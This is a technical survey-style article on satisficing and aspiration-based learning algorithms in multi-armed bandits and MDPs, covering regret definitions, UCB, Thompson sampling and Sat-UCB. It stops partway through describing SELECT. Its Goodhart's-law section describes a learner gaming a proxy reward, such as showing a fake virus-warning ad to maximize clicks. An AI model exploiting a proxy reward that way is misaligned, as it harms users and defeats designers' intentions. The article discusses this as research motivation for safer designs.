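# Satisficing and aspiration-based algorithms in bandits and reinforcement learning

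## What satisficing means for a learning agent

Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a set level, called the aspiration level, without going on to look for the best one. The idea began in economics and psychology as an account of how people choose, and machine learning researchers have since built it into programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most such programs are designed to maximize total reward. A satisficing learner typically treats any action as good enough if its average reward reaches a threshold, usually written S.

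The theory of satisficing goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of the 1950s described an "economic man" who knows his options, can calculate the consequences of each, and picks the one he ranks highest. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon replied that there was no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complicated. In one of his examples, a homeowner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price for the house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the owner takes the first offer above that price.

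A rational owner would want 25,000 dollars rather than 16,000, but one of Simon's replies to this objection was that the owner may never have both offers at once. In an appendix, Simon derived a formula for the best price to hold out for, but using it requires the probability of every offer on every future day, and ordinary sellers have nothing like that information. They start high and adjust as offers come in. Simon expected the aspiration level to rise when acceptable options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce, so a seller who starts too high will eventually come down to a price a buyer will pay. Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 variations, and that a player who looks only for a clearly winning position can manage by examining fewer than a hundred.

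Simon coined the word "satisficing" in 1956 by combining "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated the idea with a mathematical model of foraging, according to Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard's *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2017). In his 1978 lecture, on the website of the Nobel Prize (2018), he stated the rule that search ends at the first alternative that meets the aspiration level.

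Whether satisficing is sensible depends on the setting. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing is typically inferior when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known. It can do better than optimizing methods when nobody can foresee the possible outcomes or compute the best option. A learning agent falls between these cases because it doesn't know the rewards at the start but can learn about them by trying options, which takes time and may mean forgoing reward.

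### Bandits, and what it costs to find the best arm

The simplest model of that situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler in front of a machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own fixed average, which the gambler can learn only by pulling that arm. A website with several banner ads has the same problem. Each ad is an arm, a click is a reward of 1, and the arm's average is the ad's click rate. Showing the ad with the best record so far is exploitation. Showing a different one to learn more about it is exploration, which loses clicks whenever that ad turns out worse.

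Pure exploitation can leave a learner stuck on a poor arm. Suppose three arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the learner's initial estimate for each is 0.5. If it tries the worst arm first and gets two successes, its estimate for that arm rises while the others stay at 0.5. It may then pull the worst arm forever.

Researchers score a bandit learner by its regret, the total expected reward it loses by not choosing the best arm every time. Over T rounds this is

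$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A_t}]\right),$$

where μ* is the best arm's average and the other term is the expected average of the arm pulled in round t. If the best arm averages 0.6, a hundred pulls of an arm that averages 0.4 add 20 to the regret.

Some regret is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved the classic lower bound, set out by Reverdy and colleagues, that a learner that performs well across bandit problems must pull each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least as fast as log T. For Gaussian rewards with equal variance σ², this minimum is roughly 2σ² log T / Δ², where Δ is the arm's distance below the best, so halving Δ quadruples it. Telling the best arm from a near tie therefore takes the most pulls and gains the least reward per pull.

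Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore by optimism. The learner adds to each arm's average so far a bonus that shrinks as the pulls accumulate, and then pulls the arm with the highest sum. An arm can win, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains, because its average is high or because the learner has hardly explored it, and either is a reason to pull it. In the version that Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner use in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023), the index of arm i in round t is

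$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log f(t)}{n_i}}, \qquad f(t) = 1 + t\log^2 t,$$

where the first term is the arm's average so far and n_i is the number of times the learner has pulled it.

In an example from the tutorial by Russo and colleagues, a learner has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with 2 successes. The formula gives indices of about 0.75, 0.55 and 2.56, so the learner pulls arm 3. If arm 3 keeps averaging 0.4, the learner will pull it about 190 times in all before its index drops below that of arm 1.

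Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by random draws. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible average, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of being pulled therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best. In the same example, those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 for arms 1, 2 and 3, so the learner almost never pulls arm 2 but pulls arm 3 nearly a fifth of the time.

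A satisficing learner with S = 0.5 can stay with arm 1, which has averaged 0.6 over a thousand pulls. If arm 3 really averages 0.4, the satisficer gets about 37 more successes than the UCB learner, which pulls arm 3 about 185 more times. But the satisficer also won't discover that arm 3 is better if it really averages 0.8.

### Tasks with more than one step

In a bandit problem, only knowledge carries over from one pull to the next, but in a task like driving to work, each turn also determines which roads are open afterwards. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state from a given state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value function V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward under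 a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Each determines the other, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take, and Q(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state.

Q-learning is a method for estimating the action values of the best policy from experience alone, without knowing the transition probabilities. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s', the agent updates its table of estimates:

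$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. Let the reward be minus the minutes spent, and let the table hold −20 for a left turn at some junction. The driver turns left, spends 5 minutes and reaches a junction whose best entry is −11. The new estimate for the left turn is −5 − 11 = −16, so with α = 0.5 and no discounting the entry moves from −20 to −18. Because of the "max", each entry estimates the value of a turn for a driver who always takes the best turn afterwards. A satisficing driver may not, so extending satisficing to many-step tasks takes more than a rule for when to stop exploring.

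Researchers look for an optimal policy partly for historical reasons. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, trace this goal to operations research, which already had a rich theory of MDPs. They also observe that many learning tasks have plenty of good solutions and no clear best one.

### Three designs with one name

The terms "satisficing" and "aspiration-based" cover at least three kinds of agent, which can behave quite differently on the same problem, such as a bandit with three arms whose true average rewards are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

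One design stops exploring once an action clears S. Michel and colleagues give the examples of a driver who is content to arrive just in time and a radio device that needs an adequate channel and gains little from finding the best one. Their simplest algorithm pulls every arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest average so far if that average is at least S, and otherwise picks an arm at random. With S = 0.5, it may settle on the 0.6 arm or the 0.9 arm, and satisficing regret, which counts only shortfalls below S, is zero for both. A standard learner would eventually concentrate on the 0.9 arm, but *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) points out that its pulls of arms below S also keep increasing with time. The satisficing algorithm sets no upper limit on reward, so it does not avoid arms that exceed S.

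In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018), the learner instead looks for an action close to the optimum because such an action takes less information to identify. One example has K actions with fixed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. After t tries, the chance of having found the best action is at most t/K, or 0.1% when K is a million and t is a thousand. But an action within 0.05 of the maximum turns up after about twenty tries on average, however many actions there are. Thompson sampling does badly here because some untried action is almost certainly better than any seen so far, so it keeps trying new ones. Satisficing Thompson sampling (STS) aims for a designated near-optimal action, in this case the first one within 0.05 of the maximum.

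With a tolerance of 0.1, this standard rules out the 0.6 arm among the three. More reward is still better, and the learner gives up the last fraction of reward only because finding it would take too long. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026), which studies learners with a fixed level S, sets Russo and Van Roy's algorithm aside as not comparable with its own.

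The aspiration-based agent goes further and does not prefer more at all. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a set of acceptable values and require the expected total to fall inside it. In one example, the agent is told to buy ten apples or oranges in all, at no more than one euro apiece, so an expected total of eleven pieces of fruit fails just as nine does. If the target in the three-arm problem is exactly 0.5, no single arm meets it. The agent can pull the 0.4 and 0.6 arms with equal probability, or it can pull the 0.9 arm with probability 0.2 and the 0.4 arm otherwise. Both mixtures meet the target in expectation, so the agent needs another basis for choosing between them, and Dima and colleagues use that freedom to apply safety criteria.

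The SatisfIA research project distinguishes its agents from learners that raise and lower an aspiration level to earn more reward. The glossary in its *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* lists that practice separately, as a means of maximizing reward.

### Saving exploration and avoiding Goodhart's law

This work has two separate motives. One is to limit exploration, which drives both the learner that stops at S and the learner that aims for a near-optimal action. The other is doubt about the reward itself. Reverdy and colleagues mention both when they say that maximizing can be unreasonable because the problem takes too many resources to solve or because the objective is poorly defined.

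Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they give the learner a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. A website that wants to show people ads they find useful might reward clicks. Among ordinary ads, the more useful ones probably get more clicks. But the ad with the highest click rate may be one that imitates a virus warning, and the harder a program searches for clicks, the more likely it is to choose that ad. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dima and colleagues warn that a maximizer can score well in ways nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. SatisfIA is based on the premise that there may be no objective function that is safe to maximize. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top share of some baseline set of actions, are another attempt to limit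 the same damage.

A learner can achieve one of these aims and fail at the other. Regret and satisficing regret are computed from the reward in the model, so if that reward is only a proxy, we can't tell from a proof of low regret whether users clicked out of interest or alarm. A learner that needs a click rate of 5% might find the fake virus warning on its second try and show it from then on. It would save nearly all the exploration but cause the harm the designer feared. The aspiration level also matters. Shinriki and colleagues define an "optimal" level halfway between the best and second-best average rewards. Only the best arm meets that level, so the satisficer looks for the same arm as the maximizer.

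The independence also holds in the other direction. The planner that Dima and colleagues built starts with a full model of its environment and has nothing to explore, so its performance is not evidence of how fast a satisficing agent learns. SatisfIA began with learning algorithms but switched to planning after running into difficulties that had more to do with learning than with aspirations. A modest target also doesn't rule out harm, because a harmful plan may meet it as exactly as a harmless one. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm fulfils any feasible aspiration, but the safety criteria it uses to choose among the ways of fulfilling one are heuristics.

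## Stating what counts as good enough, and scoring a learner by it

Before building a satisficing learner, a designer has to decide whether "good enough" applies to an arm's average reward, each single reward, or the gap between an arm and the best one. Each choice defines regret differently, so the same behaviour can score well under one definition and badly under another. Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a learner pulls each 100 times. The 0.7 arm is 0.2 below the best and the 0.5 arm is 0.4 below it, so ordinary regret is 20 + 40 = 60.

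### A level for the average reward

The most common definition fixes a level S and adds up how far the average reward of each pulled arm falls below it. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, write satisficing regret as

$$R_T^S = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{S - \mu_{A_t},\, 0\}\right].$$

With S = 0.6, only the 0.5 arm falls short, by 0.1 per pull, so the learner scores 10. The 100 pulls of the 0.9 arm don't offset this, because the score gives no credit for exceeding S. The definition suits requirements that come from outside the bandit problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example, among others, of inventory control, where managers typically aim for a service level such as 90 or 95%. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) applies the same clipped shortfall to problems with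 resource budgets.

Michel and colleagues print the formula with the expectation inside the maximum, as max{S − E[μ], 0}, which can change the score. Read literally, their version gives a perfect score to a learner that tosses a coin in every round to choose between the 0.9 arm and the 0.5 arm, because its expected average of 0.7 is above S. The formula above adds 0.05 per round for the same learner. In their proofs, however, they multiply the expected number of pulls of each unsatisfactory arm by its shortfall, which agrees with the formula above.

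A score that ignores the surplus can hide a large difference in reward. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that settles on the 0.9 arm collects 2,000 more units of reward than one that settles on the 0.7 arm, but both get the same score. This doesn't matter if the surplus is worthless, as when a parcel arrives a day before anyone needs it. Otherwise, an experimenter should report the reward as well.

When no arm reaches S, satisficing regret grows linearly whatever the learner does. With S = 0.95, even always pulling the best arm adds 0.05 per round. The learner in the example scores 75, which is its ordinary regret of 60 plus 300 × 0.05. Every learner's score includes the same extra 15, so when S is above the best arm's mean, satisficing regret ranks learners exactly as ordinary regret does.

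Shinriki and colleagues make a similar point in explaining why they score satisficers by ordinary regret. They argue that if the level is too high, comparing satisficing regrets reduces to comparing slopes. They also want to put satisficers and Thompson sampling on one scale. Ordinary regret is reasonable for their "optimal" level, which only the best arm meets. At S = 0.6, though, it would add 0.2 per round for settling on the 0.7 arm, which a satisficer is supposed to be free to do.

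### A level for each reward

A good average is little comfort if every single result matters. In Reverdy and Leonard's *Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems* (2014), the learner is satisfied in a round only if the reward it receives in that round is at least M. Arm i achieves this with probability π_i, and the learner tries to maximize the expected number of satisfied rounds. Its regret is therefore

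$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\pi^* - \mathbb{E}[\pi_{A_t}]\right), \qquad \pi_i = \Pr(r_t \ge M \mid A_t = i),$$

where π* is the highest success probability of any arm.

For Gaussian rewards with mean m_i and standard deviation σ_i, π_i equals Φ((m_i − M)/σ_i), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An arm with steadier rewards can therefore succeed more often than an arm with a higher mean. In one of Reverdy and Leonard's simulations, M is 2, and the two arms with the highest means have means of 3 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The arm with mean 3 succeeds about 84% of the time and the arm with mean 4 about 75%, so the learner should prefer the arm with mean 3.

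The same reversal can happen in the three-arm example. If M is 0.6 and the rewards are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for the 0.9 arm and 0.1 for the other two, the success probabilities are about 0.69, 0.84 and 0.16. Pulling each arm 100 times then gives a regret of about 83 satisfied rounds, about 15 of which come from the arm with the highest average. If every reward were 0 or 1, each arm's success probability would equal its average, and the regret would be 60 again.

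Calling this objective satisficing is a little misleading, because the learner treats all rewards above M as equally good but still has to find the arm with the highest success probability. Reverdy and Leonard show that the usual logarithmic lower bound applies. In later work with Srivastava, they added a second level, Π, for the success probability itself, and called this robust satisficing. With Π = 0.65, the 0.9 and 0.7 arms are both acceptable, and the example's regret falls to about 49, all of it from the 0.5 arm.

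The level can also change from round to round. Abernethy, Amin and Zhu (2016), in *Threshold Bandits, With and Without Censored Feedback*, study a learner that sees a threshold c_t before each choice and earns 1 if the arm's result reaches it. Their first example is a delivery company whose packages come with different deadlines. Air transport is often faster but also less predictable, so the best route depends on the deadline. Regret compares the learner with a policy that picks the best arm for each threshold:

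$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_i F_i(c_t) - F_{A_t}(c_t)\right)\right], \qquad F_i(c) = \Pr(X_i \ge c).$$

With the Gaussian arms above, the steady 0.7 arm is best at a threshold of 0.6. At a threshold of 1.2, it almost never succeeds, while the 0.9 arm succeeds about 31% of the time.

Abernethy and colleagues prove a regret bound much like that of an ordinary bandit for the case where the learner always observes the result. The problem is harder if the learner observes the result only when it falls below the threshold, as when a manufacturer learns a product's exact quality only after a customer rejects it. Worst-case regret then grows with the number of different thresholds. In both cases, if the threshold is 0.6, a result of 0.59 counts the same as a result of zero.

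### A level and a degree of confidence

A learner never knows an arm's true average, so a designer may also want to say how sure it has to be. Reverdy and colleagues separate satisfaction, which means that an arm's average reaches S, from sufficiency, which means that the learner's belief that it does so exceeds 1 − δ. In the 2016 version of their paper, the regret for pulling arm i is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \max\{S - \mu_i,\, 0\} & \text{if } \Pr(\mu_i \ge S \mid \text{evidence}) \le 1-\delta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

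With δ = 0 the second line never applies, so the score equals satisficing regret. Reverdy and colleagues point out that such a learner never stops exploring, because it can't become certain in finite time. With δ above zero it eventually settles on a set of acceptable arms. In the bounds they use, the number of pulls an arm needs grows as log(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the distance between the arm's average and S. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% therefore raises that number by about half.

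This score doesn't count confident mistakes. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the 0.5 arm succeeds in nine of its first ten pulls, which has about a 1% chance. A learner with a uniform prior now puts about 97% probability on an average of at least 0.6. With δ = 0.05, further pulls of this arm add no regret until that belief drops to 95%, although each falls 0.1 short on average. The score is a sensible way to judge whether the learner acted well on its evidence, but a user who cares about results will want the plain shortfall.

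### A distance from the best arm

Sometimes there is no natural value for S, and the designer just wants something close to the best available. Russo and Van Roy allow a shortfall D from the unknown optimum R* and define satisficing regret as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \alpha^t (R^* - D - R_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor α gives later rounds less weight. Discounting makes the order of the pulls matter. With α = 0.99, ordinary regret over the 300 rounds is about 30 if the learner pulls the worst arm first and the best arm last, but only about 8 in the reverse order.

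Russo and Van Roy let the shortfall go negative, so rewards above the benchmark can offset rewards below it. Without discounting and with D = 0.1, the benchmark in the example is 0.8. The 0.9 arm contributes −10, the 0.7 arm 10 and the 0.5 arm 30, for a total of 30. They note that this satisficing regret differs from ordinary discounted regret by the constant D/(1 − α). Both measures therefore rank any two learners in the same order, and any reduction in exploration must come from the algorithm, in their case satisficing Thompson sampling.

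Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits*, do remove the credit for surpluses. They were thinking of problems like recommending restaurants, where most people hardly notice a small difference in quality but a bad meal is costly. If most of the options are nearly as good as the best, finding a good one is easy, yet the near ties can make ordinary regret very large. Their lenient regret applies a function f to each pulled arm's gap Δ from the best arm, where f is zero for gaps up to D and positive for larger ones. (They write ε for D.) They give three main examples, which produce quite different numbers for D = 0.1:

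- f(Δ) = max{Δ − D, 0} counts only the part of the gap beyond D and gives 10 + 30 = 40.
- f(Δ) = 1 for every gap above D counts the unacceptable pulls and gives 200.
- f(Δ) = Δ for every gap above D counts those gaps in full and gives 60, the same as ordinary regret, since no inferior arm is within 0.1 of the best.

Merlis and Mannor prove that ordinary regret equals the number of unacceptable pulls averaged over all tolerances from 0 to 1. In the example, 200 pulls are unacceptable for tolerances below 0.2, 100 for tolerances between 0.2 and 0.4, and none above 0.4, so the average is 0.2 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. A designer who cares about only one tolerance has little reason to minimize this average.

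Leniency reduces the exploration a learner must do. By Merlis and Mannor's lower bound, if rewards are 0 or 1, a learner that does well across problems must pull the 0.5 arm about 1.96 log T times under ordinary regret, but only about 1.20 log T times under lenient regret with D = 0.05. However, they prove that a learner with the best possible lenient regret can't keep its ordinary regret logarithmic.

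The first version of lenient regret equals satisficing regret with S set to the best average minus D, as Michel and colleagues observe. In the example, that means S = 0.8, which again gives 40. A learner can compare its own results with a fixed S, but it can't tell whether an arm averaging 0.7 is within 0.1 of the best until it has ruled out any arm averaging above 0.8. It can sometimes tell sooner if rewards have a known maximum. If no reward can exceed 1, an arm averaging 0.95 must be within 0.1 of the best, and Merlis and Mannor's algorithm achieves constant lenient regret in such cases. A relative standard also doesn't guarantee that the chosen arm is good. If the three arms averaged 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a learner that always pulled the best would have zero lenient regret, even if all three were useless.

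### One level for each objective

Many tasks have several requirements, and a high score on one may not make up for a low score on another. In *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, Hüyük and Tekin (2019) give each objective its own threshold and look for an arm that meets all of them. They compute the shortfall for each objective separately and report the regrets as a tuple.

Suppose the arms in the example have averages of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 on a second objective, and the thresholds are 0.6 for the first objective and 0.5 for the second. Only the middle arm, with averages of 0.7 and 0.6, meets both. The learner's regret is (10, 20), because the third arm misses the first threshold by 0.1 per pull and the first arm misses the second threshold by 0.2 per pull. Adding each arm's two averages would hide the third arm's shortfall, because the second and third arms both total 1.3.

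Extra objectives can make learning easier. In Hüyük and Tekin's bound, the regret from an arm depends on its largest shortfall across all objectives, so a learner can quickly reject an arm that is far below any one threshold. But comparing tuples doesn't always show which learner is better, because choosing between (10, 20) and (20, 10) requires a view about which objective matters more. The guarantee also assumes that some arm meets every threshold, which becomes harder to satisfy as the designer adds objectives.

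### Finding one good arm or sorting them all

In a thresholding bandit, the learner must identify every arm whose mean reward is above a level τ. This is a different task from the threshold bandits of Abernethy and colleagues. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass, rather than a contest for the top places. After T pulls, the learner outputs the set of arms it believes are above τ. Its loss is 1 if it has misclassified any arm outside a small margin around τ, and 0 otherwise. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead use the expected number of misclassified arms, so each additional error increases the loss.

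Neither score counts the rewards earned along the way, and this changes which arms the learner should pull. Locatelli and colleagues' algorithm concentrates on arms close to τ, since those are the hardest to classify. It is designed to make the number of pulls of each arm inversely proportional to the square of that arm's distance from τ. With τ = 0.6 and no margin, the 0.9 arm gets about 16 pulls and each of the others about 142. The 142 pulls of the 0.5 arm would add about 14 to satisficing regret, whereas a satisficer could have stayed with the 0.9 arm.

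Classifying the arms first and then exploiting one that passed doesn't solve the problem either. Michel and colleagues point out that some probability of error always remains, and that it adds to expected regret in every later round. A 1% chance of settling on the 0.5 arm adds 0.001 per round to expected satisficing regret, or 1,000 over a million rounds.

Reverdy and colleagues mistakenly claimed that satisficing regret must grow at least as fast as log T when δ = 0, even if several arms meet S. They borrowed the bound from a problem in which the learner pulls the k best arms at once and so has to find all k. Hüyük and Tekin then proved that an algorithm can keep this regret below a constant, and noted that this contradicts the earlier claim. Michel and colleagues traced the error to the borrowed bound, which does not apply because a satisficer needs only one arm above S. Their own algorithm,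 Sat-UCB, also achieves constant satisficing regret when such an arm exists.

Other tasks use a threshold to pick out one arm. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) includes one version where the correct arm is the first in a sequence to reach τ, and another where it is the arm whose average is closest to τ. If the example's arms come in the order 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and τ is 0.6, the 0.7 arm is correct in the first version. In the second, the 0.5 and 0.7 arms tie and the 0.9 arm comes last, so a higher average can make an arm a worse answer, as it can for agents that aim at an exact target.

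| Purpose | What the learner should find | Score for 100 pulls of each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible | The arm with the highest average | 60 |
| Meet a fixed requirement on average | Any arm that averages at least S | 10 with S = 0.6 |
| Meet a requirement as often as possible | The arm most likely to give at least M | About 83 satisfied rounds lost, with the Gaussian rewards above and M = 0.6 |
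| Stop once the evidence is strong enough | An arm that reaches S with probability above 1 − δ, given the evidence | 10 or less with S = 0.6 |
| Come close to the best available | Any arm within D of the best | 40 with D = 0.1, counting shortfalls only |
| Meet several requirements without trade-offs | An arm that reaches every objective's level | (10, 20) with levels of 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Sort all the options | Every arm above τ | Depends on the final classification |

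## Finding an action above a fixed level

A learner adds no more satisficing regret once it settles on an arm whose average reward exceeds S. Michel and colleagues proved that even a very simple algorithm, Simple-Sat, keeps its total satisficing regret below a constant however long it runs, provided that the best arm's average reward is above S.

After pulling each arm once, Simple-Sat plays the arm with the highest average so far if that average is at least S, and otherwise picks an arm at random. Suppose three arms have true mean rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, rewards are 0 or 1, and S = 0.6. If the first three pulls give 0, 0 and 1, the algorithm plays the third arm next, even though it is the worst. If that pull gives 0, the arm's average falls to 0.5, so no arm reaches 0.6 and the algorithm picks at random. If the first arm's next two pulls both give 1, its average rises to 2/3, and the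 algorithm then plays it unless another arm has a higher average.

Michel and colleagues bound the satisficing regret of Simple-Sat by

$$R_T^S \le \sum_{i:\,\mu_i < S}\left(\Delta_i + \frac{2}{\Delta_i} + \frac{2\Delta_i}{(\mu^*-S)^2}\right), \qquad \Delta_i = S - \mu_i.$$

In the example, only the 0.5 arm is in the sum, with Δ = 0.1. The first term is the regret from its initial pull. The second covers rounds in which the arm looks better than it is. If rewards are about as noisy as a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the chance that this arm still averages at least 0.6 after n pulls is at most exp(−0.005n). Summing these chances over all n gives at most 200 mistaken pulls, for a regret of at most 20.

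The third term covers rounds in which the best arm's average is below 0.6. Simple-Sat picks at random only when every arm's average is below 0.6, and it is then as likely to pull the bad arm as the best one. The chance that the 0.9 arm averages less than 0.6 after n pulls is at most exp(−0.045n). Summing over n gives at most about 22 bad pulls, or 2.2 in regret. The whole bound is 0.1 + 20 + 2.2, or about 22.

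If the best arm averages 0.61 instead, the third term alone is 2 × 0.1/0.01² = 2,000. A learner that pulled the bad arm in every round would need 20,000 rounds to lose that much, so the bound is uninformative for shorter runs. Even with the best arm at 0.9, a constant bound isn't necessarily small. By the usual logarithmic formula, an ordinary UCB learner pulls the 0.5 arm about 12.5 log T times, which adds 1.25 log T to satisficing regret, or about 17 after a million rounds. However, the bound for Simple-Sat is a worst case, and the algorithm may do much better in practice.

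### Why a known level removes the dependence on time

Simple-Sat adapts a method for ordinary regret. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, studied a learner that knows the best arm's true average and the gap Δ to the next best, but not which arm is which. With two arms, their learner plays the arm with the higher average so far if that average is above the halfway point between the two true averages, and otherwise plays both. Its regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ.

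The reference point lets the learner correct its mistakes. The learner pulls the bad arm only if that arm's average is misleadingly high or the good arm's is misleadingly low. In either case, it keeps pulling the arm it has misjudged, and the probability that the error persists shrinks geometrically with the number of pulls. The sum of these probabilities is therefore finite.

An ordinary learner has no such reference. If the 0.9 arm starts badly and the 0.7 arm takes the lead, the 0.7 arm's rewards don't show that a better arm exists. The learner has to keep trying the other arms, less and less often, and the total number of these pulls grows as log T. Bubeck and colleagues show that knowing only the gap Δ doesn't remove this logarithmic growth. In their example, one arm always pays 0 and the other averages either Δ or −Δ. Pulling the first arm gives no information about the second, and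 any learner's regret over T rounds is at least log(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ) in one of the two cases. Knowing only the best arm's average is also not enough to keep regret on the order of 1/Δ for every possible gap. A satisficer is in a better position because S separates the acceptable arms from the rest.

The usual argument for a logarithmic lower bound doesn't apply to a satisficer. The argument is roughly that if a learner rarely pulls the 0.5 arm, we could raise that arm's average above 0.9 without the learner detecting the change, and it would then lose reward in nearly every round. But a satisficer with S = 0.6 that has settled on the 0.7 arm loses nothing by its own standard when another arm improves. Reverdy and colleagues borrowed their mistaken bound from a problem in which the learner would have to pull the 0.9 and 0.7 arms together, and so would need to determine that both are better than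 the 0.5 arm.

Satisficing still requires some exploration of every arm. Michel and colleagues adapt another result of Bubeck and colleagues to show that, in the worst case, regret is at least a constant times the sum of 1/Δ_i over the arms below S. The second term of their bound therefore cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

A learner that tests the arms for a while and then commits to one cannot correct a wrong choice. To reduce its chance of error to about 1/T, it would need a number of test pulls that grows as log T. Simple-Sat avoids this problem because it never commits. If it selects an arm because of a few lucky rewards, it drops that arm when the arm's average falls below S.

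### When the level may be out of reach

A designer may not know whether any arm meets S. If none does, Simple-Sat spends much of its time picking at random, which can be far worse than ordinary learning. Sat-UCB, also by Michel and colleagues, deals with both cases. After pulling each arm once, it chooses as follows in every round:

1. If any arm's average so far is at least S, it plays one of those arms.
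2. If not, it looks at each arm's UCB index, which is the average so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. If any index is at least S, it picks at random among the arms that qualify.
3. If every index is below S, it plays the arm with the highest index, as the standard UCB algorithm does.

When the best arm is above S, satisficing regret has the same constant bound as before, but with 7 instead of 2 in the last term. In the example, this raises the bound from about 22 to about 28. When no arm exceeds S, satisficing regret may unavoidably grow linearly, so Michel and colleagues bound ordinary regret instead. The leading term of this bound is the sum of 2 log T/(μ* − μ_i) over the inferior arms, as for UCB. With S = 0.95 and the same three arms, this term is 15 log T. The extra steps don't change the leading term because an arm qualifies for them only if its index is at least S, and so at least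 the best arm's average. The standard proof for UCB already counts such pulls.

If S exactly equals the best arm's true average, only the logarithmic bound applies. The arm's observed average will often be slightly below S, which triggers more exploration. According to Michel and colleagues, an algorithm by Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2019) can be adapted to keep satisficing regret constant even in this case.

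Sat-UCB+ is a simpler variant without the random picks. If no arm's average reaches S, it follows UCB. If several do, it picks the arm with the largest share of its confidence interval above S. Michel and colleagues found that it performed better than Sat-UCB but could not prove a constant bound for it. Their proof for Sat-UCB relies on random picks giving the best arm as many chances as any bad arm, which UCB does not guarantee. An earlier draft included a proof for essentially this variant, but a conference reviewer found an error in it.

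The simulations used 20 arms with normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1. In one setting, the average rewards were evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95 and S was 0.8, so four arms were acceptable. Over 100 runs, the satisficing regret of Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ levelled off. The satisficing regret of UCB and the other algorithms, including the one that Reverdy and colleagues designed for satisficing, kept growing. Sat-UCB+ had the lowest regret and varied less between runs.

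With S = 1, which no arm reached, Sat-UCB usually had slightly more ordinary regret than UCB because it explored more at the start. Sat-UCB+ did much better than both in the early rounds, and its ordinary regret was nearly constant when S was only just above the best average. An unreachable level can therefore be useful if it is close to the best average, because an arm whose observed average rises above it by luck is likely to be one of the best.

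### Too many arms to test each one

These methods break down when there are infinitely many arms, as when a shop can charge any price between 0 and 4 dollars. The satisficing gap Δ is the distance between S and the expected reward of the best unsatisfactory arm. If expected revenue changes smoothly with price, some prices fall short of the target by arbitrarily small amounts, so the term 2/Δ has no upper limit. These near misses do little harm, however, because an arm that falls short by δ adds at most δT to the total shortfall over T rounds.

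In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, Feng, Ma and Zhu present SELECT, an algorithm whose regret bound depends on the exceeding gap instead of the satisficing gap. The exceeding gap is the distance from S up to the best arm. In the pricing example, it is positive whenever the target is below the highest achievable revenue, and adding more prices that fall just short of the target doesn't change it.

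SELECT uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to suggest candidates. It works in rounds that get longer, and with finitely many arms, round i goes as follows:

1. Run an ordinary learner, such as UCB or Thompson sampling, for 4^i steps. Choose one of those steps at random and take the arm that the learner pulled in it as the candidate.
2. Pull the candidate another 4^i times, whatever the results.
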